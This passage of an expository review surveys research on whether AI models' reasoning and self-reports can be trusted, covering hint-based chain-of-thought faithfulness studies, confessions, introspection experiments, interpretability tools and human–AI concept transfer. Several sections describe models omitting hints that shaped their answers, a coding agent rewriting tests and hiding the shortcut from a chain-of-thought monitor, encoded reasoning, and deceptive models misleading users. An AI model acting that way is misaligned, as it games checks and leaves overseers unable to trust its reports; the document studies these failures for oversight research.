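| The question's metadata gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
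| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods disagree most about the professor hint. The keyword search counts a chain of thought as faithful if it contains a phrase like "the professor believes", while Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model can mention the professor and then present a technical argument as its reason for choosing the same option. That would pass the keyword search but fail Claude's test, and such cases probably account for much of the gap. The method also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B comes first of the 12 with keywords and the panel, at 98.9%, and seventh with Claude, at 68.3%. Young didn't compare either method with human judgements, so it isn't clear which is more accurate.

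By Claude's figures, the rate at which models acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained very little of this variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but QwQ acknowledged hints 56.3% of the time and OLMo 81.0%. Young concludes that training and model family matter more than size. This fits the data, but the models differ in too many ways for the study to show which part of training is responsible.

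DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in Anthropic's study. To explain the gap, Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the judge applied a broader criterion, and that the company serving the model may have updated it. Any of these could raise the rate without a change in how candid reasoning models are, so it would be a mistake to read these results as progress since 2025.

The test can also wrongly count a change as caused by the hint, because almost any added text can change a close decision. Suppose 5% of answers would have changed anyway, spread evenly over the other three options. About 1.7% of runs would then switch to the hinted option by chance. The hint about an earlier conversation changed only 10.9% of answers, so around 100 of its 650 cases could be due to chance, and the reasoning wouldn't be expected to mention the hint in those. Excluding them would raise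 the acknowledgment rate from 35.5% to about 42%, still the lowest of the five.

### Reasoning text and final answers

Reasoning models produce a chain of thought and then a final answer, and a user may see only the answer. Using a keyword search alone, Young found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero.

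*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a hint changed a model's answer, across 12 open-weight models. The models acknowledged the hint only in their reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in the final answer in 0.5%, in neither in 11.8%, and in both in the remaining 32% or so.

Young interprets the gap as suppression: the models recognise the hint's influence but withhold it from the user. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and people filling in a multiple-choice form don't usually add a note on how they chose. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask the models directly whether anything in the prompt besides the question affected their answer. Either way, a person who reads only the final answer will miss most of the acknowledgments of the hint.

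### What an omission leaves intact

An account that omits a hint the model used is incomplete, but the rest of it may still be accurate and useful. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a chain of thought can help people monitor a model without mirroring its computation perfectly, as long as it correlates with the behaviour they're worried about.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives a reason to expect such a correlation in his part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. A model can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps for each token it produces, but it can write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue from there. Hard tasks therefore push a model to write its intermediate results in the chain of thought.

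A model can copy an option from a hint in hardly any steps, so it doesn't need to write anything down. The hint test therefore examines an influence that is particularly easy to leave out of the written reasoning. A plan to sabotage a software project over several days would take many more steps, and would be harder to carry out without leaving evidence in the text. Nanda doesn't expect such plans to stay this hard to hide, because larger models can do more computation between one token and the next.

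How often the behaviour occurs also affects whether a low rate of acknowledgment is good enough. If an agent takes the same improper shortcut ten times, with an independent 25% chance of mentioning it each time, someone who reads all ten chains of thought has a 94% chance of seeing at least one mention. If the agent takes the shortcut only once, the reader has a 75% chance of missing it.

Even a chain of thought that mentions every hint may play no part in producing the answer. To test for this, Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model wasn't relying on the written steps. Young reports that this reliance varied a great deal from task to task, so a chain of thought may help explain the answer to one kind of problem and have almost no bearing on the answer to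 another.

Models also leave things out when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines cases in which a model reached its answer through a blatantly illogical step without acknowledging it. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked in a separate session to grade its own reasoning, it flagged a bad step in all 13 answers where people had confirmed one. The paper takes this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors. But Claude also flagged 40 of its 56 other answers, so its perfect score on the 13 is much weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that flags most of its answers will catch most of the bad ones even if it can't tell which they are.

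### Why rewarding good-looking reasoning can backfire

Training a model to write reasoning that looks honest and sound may change only the text. Suppose a coding agent earns 10 points when its program passes a set of tests. It can fix the program properly, which works 40% of the time, or take a shortcut by rewriting the tests, which always works. The developer adds a monitor that reads the chain of thought and deducts 8 points for mentioning the shortcut.

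| What the agent does | Average reward without the monitor | Average reward with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to fix the program | 4 | 4 |
| Rewrites the tests and mentions it | 10 | 2 |
| Rewrites the tests without mentioning it | 10 | 10 |

Without the deduction, the agent gains nothing by hiding the shortcut, so the developer may read about it in the chain of thought and protect the tests. Once the deduction is added, the agent earns the most reward by taking the shortcut silently, and the chain of thought looks better but gives her less information. If she had used the monitor only to alert her and kept its verdicts out of the reward, it wouldn't have given the agent any incentive to change what it wrote.

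Training can cause a model's stated reasons not to match its behaviour, even when the model isn't rewarded for how those reasons look. Young reports that in Anthropic's 2025 study, reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints that earned them reward, but the models mentioned this less than 2% of the time. At a rate of 2%, a person who reads ten chains of thought has only an 18% chance of seeing a mention. Young also cites Roger and Greenblatt, who showed that models can encode reasoning in text that looks ordinary to people. Monitoring can also become harder from one model to the next, as OpenAI reported in September 2026 about the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra.

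### Confessions

In December 2025, Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI proposed leaving a model's main answer alone and asking the model for a separate report. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes how they fine-tuned GPT-5 Thinking to confess when it had violated its instructions. In an example dialogue, the model reports that it answered incorrectly and wrote code against instructions.

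Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a mix of objectives such as correctness, style and safety, as VentureBeat explains. A model can score well by covering up a shortcut or overstating its confidence. To address this, the method rewards the confession separately, based only on whether it is honest.

In the coding example, suppose an accurate confession earns 1 point and a false one earns nothing. An agent that rewrites the tests gets 10 points for passing them whatever it confesses, so it ends with 11 if it admits the shortcut and 10 if it denies it. It gains nothing from a false confession, like a sender in Crawford and Sobel's model whose interests match the receiver's.

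The agent also keeps its 10 points for the shortcut, so the confession reward doesn't discourage taking shortcuts. Confessions are useful only if somebody acts on them, for example by rejecting the work or repairing the tests. If the developer instead deducted points from the main reward after each confession, the agent would again have a reason to hide its shortcuts.

Confessions have other limits. During training, a person or an automated judge has to decide whether a confession is honest. If the judge doesn't notice that the agent rewrote the tests, it will reward a false statement that nothing went wrong, and training will teach the agent to deny whatever the judge tends to miss. An agent also can't confess to breaking a rule it had no way of knowing about, so even an honest agent might have reported full compliance in AM-Bench's runs with missing constraints. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils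 ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* (2025) describes the method as a proof of concept.

Confessions about actions are much easier to judge than confessions about reasons. The software around an agent can record every file the agent opens, and a judge can compare the confession with that record. No such record shows whether a professor's opinion changed the model's answer. To report that honestly, the model would need some access to its own internal states.

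### Testing whether models can detect their own states

Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, applied the logic of the hint test inside the network in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by planting a known state there and checking whether the model reported it. He first recorded a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, as it was about to respond to "Tell me about" followed by a word. He subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern associated with that word. He then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into its network, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

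A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly and answered coherently. At the injection layer and strength that worked best, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. To check whether the injections simply made the model more likely to answer yes, Lindsey also asked it unrelated questions to which the usual answer was no. The injections did not make it more likely to answer yes to these.

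Failures were often strange. When Lindsey injected the pattern for "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. The prompt in the main experiment told the model that some trials would contain an injection. When Lindsey left this out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. The prompt in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up study, also tells the model that some trials will contain an injection.

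In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply, where it made no sense, and asked about it in the next turn. The model said it was an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations that preceded the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Its account of its intention therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as the text of the conversation. But Lindsey had injected that state, so the model was claiming an intention it had not formed itself.

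Lindsey describes these abilities as highly unreliable, and he tested only Anthropic models released before Claude Sonnet 4.5. He also warns that even when a model correctly detects a concept, much of the other detail in its report may be invented. For example, a model may report that a thought feels intense or out of place, but the experiment confirms only that the model detected something and named the right concept.

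### Introspection or a reaction to anything odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such experiments don't establish introspection. To count as introspection, they say, a report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone, and it must come from a representation of those states rather than from the states acting directly on the output. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some size would detect many injections without any self-monitoring.

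Some earlier studies fail the first condition. In one, a model had to predict which of three categories described how strongly it favoured its own knowledge over a false claim in the prompt. Researchers had computed the categories from the model's activations. Llama 3-70B was right 46% of the time on one version of the task. Singh and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the names in the question, such as "France" and "Rome", as the network receives them before any processing, and it was right 50% of the time. The model may therefore have been judging the question rather than itself, much as OLMo 3 learned which questions are hard in general when Moon trained it on its own results.

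Lindsey's experiment meets the first condition, because the injection doesn't appear in the prompt. But every injection makes the model's state unusual, so a model that reacts to any unusual state would get the same score as one that detects injections. To separate these two possibilities, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without injecting anything.

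Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections in the original test. But they also often classified the obsession prompts as injections. When the researchers offered "manipulated prompt" as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish manipulated prompts from injections.

Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat the test on the version of Claude that Lindsey used, because only Anthropic can alter its activations. Claude also had to name the injected concept, which it couldn't do just by noticing something odd. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because injecting a pattern for "bread" also makes a model more likely to produce the word "bread". Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models lack introspection, and they think developers could probably train models to tell the two kinds of trial apart.

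An alarm that responds to any unusual state could still be useful, as long as nobody relies on its explanation of the cause. If someone asks a model why it keeps mentioning bread, she needs to know whether the cause is the prompt or something inside the network, and these models couldn't reliably identify which.

### Reading what a model is ready to put into words

People may not need to ask the model if they can read its internal states. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces a tool for this called the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words a model's internal state makes it more likely to produce, immediately or later.

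Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the model's state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text. The Anthropic group measured how a small change to it affects the final layer at the same position and every later one, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying a state by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words. Averaging over many texts picks out what the model is generally ready to put into words, rather than what one particular context draws out. When the group told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", though neither number appeared in the output.

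The group also tested whether these states cause the model's reports. They asked it to think of a sport and name it, and the lens showed "soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they replaced the soccer pattern with the one for rugby, the model reported rugby. They then split each concept's full pattern into the part the lens can read, which made up only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variance, and the remainder. Swapping the readable part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength.

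A model's reports therefore seem to draw on a small part of what goes on inside it, while other behaviour can proceed without that part. Anthropic says that Claude could still write fluently and recall simple facts when researchers stopped it from using these states. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who contributed to the commentary, describe an experiment in which the group gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, but it continued the passage in Spanish.

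This is one way a report can be false without deception. The model's answer accurately reflected the state that governs its reports, but a different state governed its writing. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that something similar explains an earlier Anthropic finding that a model's description of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had reached the sum. This separation would also limit what confessions can achieve, since training a model to report honestly won't help if the relevant process never reaches the states it can report.

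The lens can reveal information that is missing from a model's answer. When the group gave a model fabricated search results, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "injection", although the output didn't necessarily express any suspicion. Nanda reproduced the core findings on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The example of the fabricated search results impressed him because he hadn't thought of that explanation himself. He expects the lens to be good at suggesting hypotheses about odd behaviour but less good at confirming them, with many false positives.

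He is also more cautious about experiments in which the group removed a concept and watched the model's behaviour change. Removing the pattern for a word also makes the model less likely to write that word, and this alone could change what it does next. A more basic limit is that the lens describes every state in single tokens from the model's vocabulary, so it can miss a concept that takes several words to express.

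## Can people and systems come to understand each other's concepts?

The Jacobian lens relies on existing words to describe what a model represents. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) of Google DeepMind doubt that ordinary words fit well. Their premise is that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, and that each has some that the other lacks. Even where both seem to share a concept, such as the idea of a good answer, the researchers expect a close look to reveal differences.

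Their example of a concept that only a machine had comes from Go. In 2016, AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol astonished expert players. The program may have recognised a general pattern on the board that human players had never thought of, and people have not yet worked out what it was.

If the premise is right, understanding a model and controlling it are parts of one communication problem. People have to learn the model's concepts to understand it, and get their own concepts across to control it. Familiar labels can hide differences between the two sets of concepts. OpenAI researchers found a single value inside a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, as a reminder that it may differ from what people mean by sentiment.

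Experiments can test how far the premise holds. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) still found many strong correspondences between the program's internal representations and human chess concepts. A machine can therefore arrive at many of our concepts without human examples, and the disagreement is about the concepts that people and machines don't share.

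### Training a new word

Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words as a remedy. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers add a new word to the vocabulary as a token and train only its embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt doesn't contain that word.

To train the word, they need prompts that contain it, each paired with a response that shows the concept and one that doesn't. If $E_w$ is the new embedding, $x$ the prompt, $y_c$ the response they want and $y_r$ the one they don't, training looks for

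$$\min_{E_w}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\right],$$

where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the model comes to favour $y_c$ over $y_r$. The word ends up meaning whatever separates the two kinds of response.

One of their words concerned length. They asked Gemma, a small Google model, for responses of 400 to 600 words or 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma never met these limits when the request used the ordinary word "ensure", but met them much more often when the new word replaced it. Another word was for variety. When Gemma was asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a number picked at random. Ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. With the new word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses varied much more.

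Both words carry a human concept to the model. To learn a concept from the model instead, the researchers had Gemma score its own responses and trained a word for "good" on the highest and lowest scorers. When they used the word to ask for an extremely good tiramisu recipe, Gemma replied effusively. When they asked for one that was extremely *not* good, Gemma declined, saying it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. A person can learn from this that Gemma gives refusals low marks, but the researchers could have learned that by reading the low-scoring training responses. The effect was also modest. Across 50 responses of each kind, Gemma gave the "good" ones an average of 3.8 out of 5 and the "not good" ones 3.2, though it gives most answers a 4.

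### Asking the model what its new words mean

A word trained this way is a list of numbers, which no person can read. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked the model to explain such words. They trained seven words for a newer Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, using 2,100 examples for each. They then asked the model for synonyms of each word and had it answer twelve questions about the word's meaning. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into one description.

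To test these accounts, the group put each one into a prompt in place of the new word. The table shows how much of the gap they closed between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples. A figure above 100% means the responses were more extreme than the examples.

| What the word was for | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
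| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions did surprisingly well, given that the training examples never described the behaviour they showed. But a description can score highly without being accurate. The description of the word for wrong answers, for example, was an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of random characters. That produces wrong answers, more so than the training examples did, but it would give readers a poor idea of what those examples were like.

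Another weakness of the synonyms is that they seem to describe where the training began rather than what it taught. Training has to start from some existing embedding, and four of the words started from the embedding of "single". The model's synonyms for the word that made Gemma overuse "like" were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". For the word for short answers, which started from "accurate", they were "exact", "precise" and "accurate".

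An informal experiment with a new word for one-sentence answers produced the strangest result. Gemma gave "lack" as one of the word's synonyms. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The effect carried over to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median response fell from 37 sentences to 4, although nobody had trained Gemini on the new word. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that affects models in a way people wouldn't expect from its meaning.

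The group is relying on its own impression that people wouldn't expect this effect. Someone who received the baffling request for "a lack answer" might well write something short too. Odd wording may also have some effect by itself, since asking for "a text answer" closed 60% of the gap for one-sentence answers, but it can't be the whole explanation, because "a record answer" closed none of it. Still, if some words affect a model in ways their meaning doesn't suggest, a person can't tell what a prompt will do just by reading it.

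### Do we need new words?

Hewitt and colleagues argue against several rival views, including the view that the gap between human and machine concepts will close by itself as models grow. Its supporting argument is that today's models already handle poems, code and emails that earlier ones couldn't. Hewitt and colleagues reply that adding one meaningless word to a prompt can still change a response drastically for reasons nobody can follow. They also expect the gap to widen once machines surpass people, because people by definition won't know how to do the things only machines can do.

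The second reply is weaker than it looks, because superhuman performance can come from speed alone. A pocket calculator multiplies far better than any person, but not because it has a different concept of multiplication. A superhuman system may have new concepts, but its performance doesn't show that it does. The reply does show that the trend may not continue. We can expect models that learn from human writing to pick up human concepts, but we can't infer much from this about what they will learn once they have learned all they can from human writing.

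Another rival view is that existing words are enough, because a longer description can express any new concept. Hewitt and colleagues grant that this may be possible but object that it would be cumbersome, as if we had to describe a house every time instead of saying "house", and couldn't form words like "houseboat". They make a good case that new words are convenient, but they give up the claim in the paper's title that we can't understand AI without them.

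The follow-up further supports the rival view, because descriptions in ordinary English did almost as well as the trained words. This was a fairly easy test, since the researchers had chosen concepts like flattery that English can already name. In a harder test, they trained a word for answers that are more probable under a Gemini model than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 28% of the time after seeing five examples in its prompt, and 67% of the time with the new word. The new word gave people more control than the examples did, but it didn't give them understanding, because someone who uses it successfully still can't say what makes an answer probable under Gemini.

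Stronger models may also need less help learning a concept. When the group put ten examples of one into the prompt instead of training a word, Gemma fell far short, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did quite well.

Some researchers would rather map every circuit in the network than rely on words. Hewitt and colleagues point out that biologists have mapped the entire nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* without thereby understanding how it works. A complete map of a network may be similarly inadequate, but a partial map can still answer a particular question, as the Jacobian lens did for the fabricated search results.

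New words are therefore useful for getting a concept into a model, but when the concept starts in the model, people still have to learn it even after they have a word for it.

### Getting concepts out of AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people a machine's concepts without words. Chess suited the experiment because people have studied it for centuries and AlphaZero plays it better than any human.

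The researchers treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal activations. AlphaZero chooses moves by exploring a tree of possible continuations. From this tree, the researchers took the line of play it preferred and compared it with a line it rated lower. If some concept explains the preference, it should be more strongly present along the preferred line. They therefore looked for a vector $v$ that solves

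$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t,$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred and the inferior line. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$, sets most of them to zero, so the vector picks out only a few features. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a working version must require some margin between the two sides.) Where good play avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality points the other way.

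Most vectors found this way are useless to a chess player, because some represent ideas that everyone knows and others fit only a single position. To favour advanced ideas, the researchers searched only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then applied two filters.

The first filter was teachability. For each concept, they collected positions in which the concept's vector separated the best line of play from a worse one. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. In the examples they plot, it improved much more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

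The second filter was novelty. The researchers recorded AlphaZero's activations on 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from human games, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than those from human games, regardless of how many directions they used. This removed another 27.1%, leaving less than 2% of the original candidates.

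A concept that passes the novelty filter is rare in human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them. Some people may still know it, since a player can understand an idea that seldom comes up or that seems too risky to try. The researchers admit that novelty is partly a matter of judgement, because almost any advanced idea in chess is related to a familiar one.

### Teaching the grandmasters

The students were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, four of the strongest chess players in the world. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles that drew on the same concepts. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. A solution counted as correct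 if it matched AlphaZero's move.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop somewhere else, provoking Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left Black's king more exposed, which in one continuation made a queen sacrifice worthwhile for White. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first, and two afterwards.

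| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, but there were so few puzzles that the fourth player's gain was one extra solution. Results rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If the teaching had no effect and each change was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, the chance of at least eight rises among the ten changes would be about 5%.

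Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But that standard error looks too small. Eight of the 13 scores rose and two fell, for a total gain of 11 puzzles, so the standard error can't be below about 0.32. The average gain is still more than twice that, so the result may well be real, but it is much less certain than the published figure implies. The researchers call it a proof of concept.

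Even a real improvement could come from players simply starting to look for less natural moves after seeing AlphaZero's solutions to 12 or 16 puzzles. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that top players search for surprising moves anyway. They could have checked by giving some grandmasters random positions from AlphaZero's games, as they did with the student network. Without such a comparison, the study can't show whether players learned particular concepts or just got used to AlphaZero's style.

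The scores may also miss some learning. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) note in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study, that in the final phase the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one. A correct move also didn't always show understanding. One grandmaster found the right pawn move in a position where AlphaZero valued space over material, but missed part of the plan behind it and later failed a new puzzle on the same concept.

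It's harder to say what the players who improved had learned. The researchers concede that it may not be clear what the puzzles for one concept have in common, and that the concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying. So the grandmasters may have learned to choose some of AlphaZero's moves without being able to state the idea that unites them, as people do with many skills. But players can't easily question an idea they can't state, and in this study they couldn't ask why AlphaZero rejected the moves they preferred. The researchers suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it responds.

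### From Michie's criteria to a two-way protocol

The hope that machines would teach people is much older than AlphaZero. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) traces it to the computer scientist Donald Michie. In 1982 he described a "human window", the range of reasoning that a brain can follow given its limits on memory and computation. In 1988 he proposed three grades of machine learning. A weak system only has to improve its own performance. A strong one must also convey what it has learned in a form people can understand. An ultra-strong one must teach people well enough that they perform better themselves.

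The grandmaster study is a test of the ultra-strong criterion, though Michie expected machines to express what they had learned in symbols rather than through examples. His criteria cover only what passes from machine to person. Baskar and colleagues designed a protocol to cover both directions, in which a person and a system take turns sending messages about a case. Each message contains a prediction, an explanation and a tag. The sender chooses the tag by comparing its own prediction and explanation with those in the last message it received.

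| | Explanations agree | Explanations disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions match | Ratify | Revise or refute |
| Predictions differ | Revise or refute | Reject |

Where the table gives two options, the sender revises if they change their own prediction or explanation in response, and refutes if they don't.

An exchange is intelligible for one side if that side ratifies or revises at least once and never rejects. It is two-way intelligible if this holds for both sides. Two stricter grades use Michie's terms. An exchange is strongly intelligible for a side that only ratifies or revises, and ultra-strongly intelligible if that side also revises at least once.

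### An exchange about an X-ray

Baskar and colleagues describe a real case in which a system classified a chest X-ray as not showing Covid. Its explanation included a low probability of air-space opacification, which appears as cloudy patches in the lungs. A senior radiologist objected that the explanation had missed a cloudy patch in the upper right lung that was consistent with Covid. Baskar and colleagues count this objection as a refutation.

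Suppose the radiologist's own prediction is Covid. She sends it with the patch as her explanation and the tag "refute". The system analyzes the image again, changes its prediction to Covid, cites the patch, and tags its message "revise". She now agrees with both the prediction and the explanation, so she ratifies, and the system ratifies in return. The exchange is two-way intelligible. It is ultra-strongly intelligible for the system, which revised once and never refuted, but not even strongly intelligible for the radiologist, because she began by refuting.

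Taken literally, the table would have required her to tag her first message as a rejection instead, because she disagreed with both the prediction and the explanation. The exchange would then have counted as unintelligible to her, even though she understood the explanation well enough to point out exactly what it had left out. The people who later tested the protocol avoided this problem by allowing rejections only after a set number of messages.

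A more serious limitation is that the tags record agreement even when what was agreed is wrong. If the radiologist had mistaken a harmless shadow for a patch and the system had accepted the mistake, every tag would have been the same.

### What the trial found

Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, tested the protocol with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two tasks. In one, the model diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. No radiologists were available, so a database of expert diagnoses and reports stood in for the human, and a second language model judged whether two explanations agreed. In the other, the model proposed ways to make 20 drug molecules and exchanged messages with a chemist among the authors. Two more chemists with different levels of training then repeated this task. Each session was limited to ten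 messages.

The table shows the number of sessions out of 20. The X-ray figures are medians of five runs.

| | X-ray database | Author | Chemist 1 | Chemist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way intelligible | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| Strong for the human side | 4 | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| Ultra-strong for the human side | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ultra-strong for the system | 15 | 10 | 8 | 11 |

Between 17 and 19 sessions in each condition were two-way intelligible, but this criterion is easy to meet. A model that copied whatever the human side had last sent would meet it by revising once and receiving a ratification. The count therefore can't show whether a model understood an objection or just adopted the human side's answer.

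In the X-ray sessions, the researchers guarded against this by letting the model revise only when its accuracy on a separate set of cases improved. Its performance on test cases also rose as sessions grew longer, which is better evidence that the exchange helped than the tags are. The two additional chemists worked without the safeguard, and Mestha and colleagues found that in those sessions the model could count as understanding the human's messages without performing any better.

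In every session that was strong for the human side, the human side ratified the model's first answer and the model ratified back, so there was almost no dialogue. Whenever the human side disagreed at first, it refuted at some point instead of only revising.

No session was ultra-strong for the human side. This was inevitable with the X-rays, because a database can't revise its answers. The chemists could have revised theirs, so the absence of ultra-strong sessions among them is more interesting. A chemist may still have learned something, since a session in which she refuted one proposal and later revised her view would not qualify. But the trial offers no clear case of the model teaching a person, which is what Michie's highest grade was meant to identify. The group measured only the model's performance, because it is hard to establish a baseline for experts with different backgrounds.

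Baskar and colleagues also assume that the two sides in their protocol already share a sense of when two predictions match and when two explanations agree, an assumption Hewitt and colleagues would dispute. If a chemist and a model use the phrase "a good synthesis route" differently, they can ratify each other's messages without detecting the difference.

### A model that adapts to its user

A good teacher catches misunderstandings by keeping track of what the student has and hasn't grasped. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that language models do the same when they explain themselves. Over many turns of conversation, the model would infer what its user knows and where she is confused, and use this to offer explanations she hadn't thought to ask for. She would in turn understand the model better. They contrast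 this with "inspective" methods, in which researchers study a model's internals without its help.

Their examples are hypothetical. In one, a language model with AlphaZero's skill tutors a chess player who understands sacrifices but struggles with slower, positional play. The model names a superhuman concept, sets puzzles just beyond what the player can solve alone, and answers questions. The player would have both a name for the concept and a way to ask about it, which the grandmasters lacked.

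The method depends on a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues concede that it may miss important behaviour in a model that is trying to mislead its user, and they recommend inspective methods for high-stakes uses such as checking for hidden goals. Worse, the method could help such a model deceive its user, because knowing what a person finds convincing is as useful for misleading her as for teaching her. Even a well-meaning model might learn to stop explaining once its user felt satisfied, possibly well before she understood.

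They suggest that conversation might still help with a deceptive model if researchers altered its internal states while questioning it. The model would have to keep its answers consistent with evidence it didn't control. But inconsistent answers wouldn't prove deceit. When Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread", Claude claimed to have intended a word that he had inserted into its response, and nothing suggests that it was lying. To interpret contradictions, researchers would need to know how an honest model responds to the same alterations.

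Testing whether such conversations work is difficult because each user's replies affect the model's next response. No two people receive the same explanation, and a researcher can't easily repeat a conversation or change one thing about it. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring results outside the conversation, such as whether developers find faults in a model faster. Researchers could also ask users to predict what the model will do in new cases, and compare their accuracy with that of people who spent the same time reading a fixed explanation.

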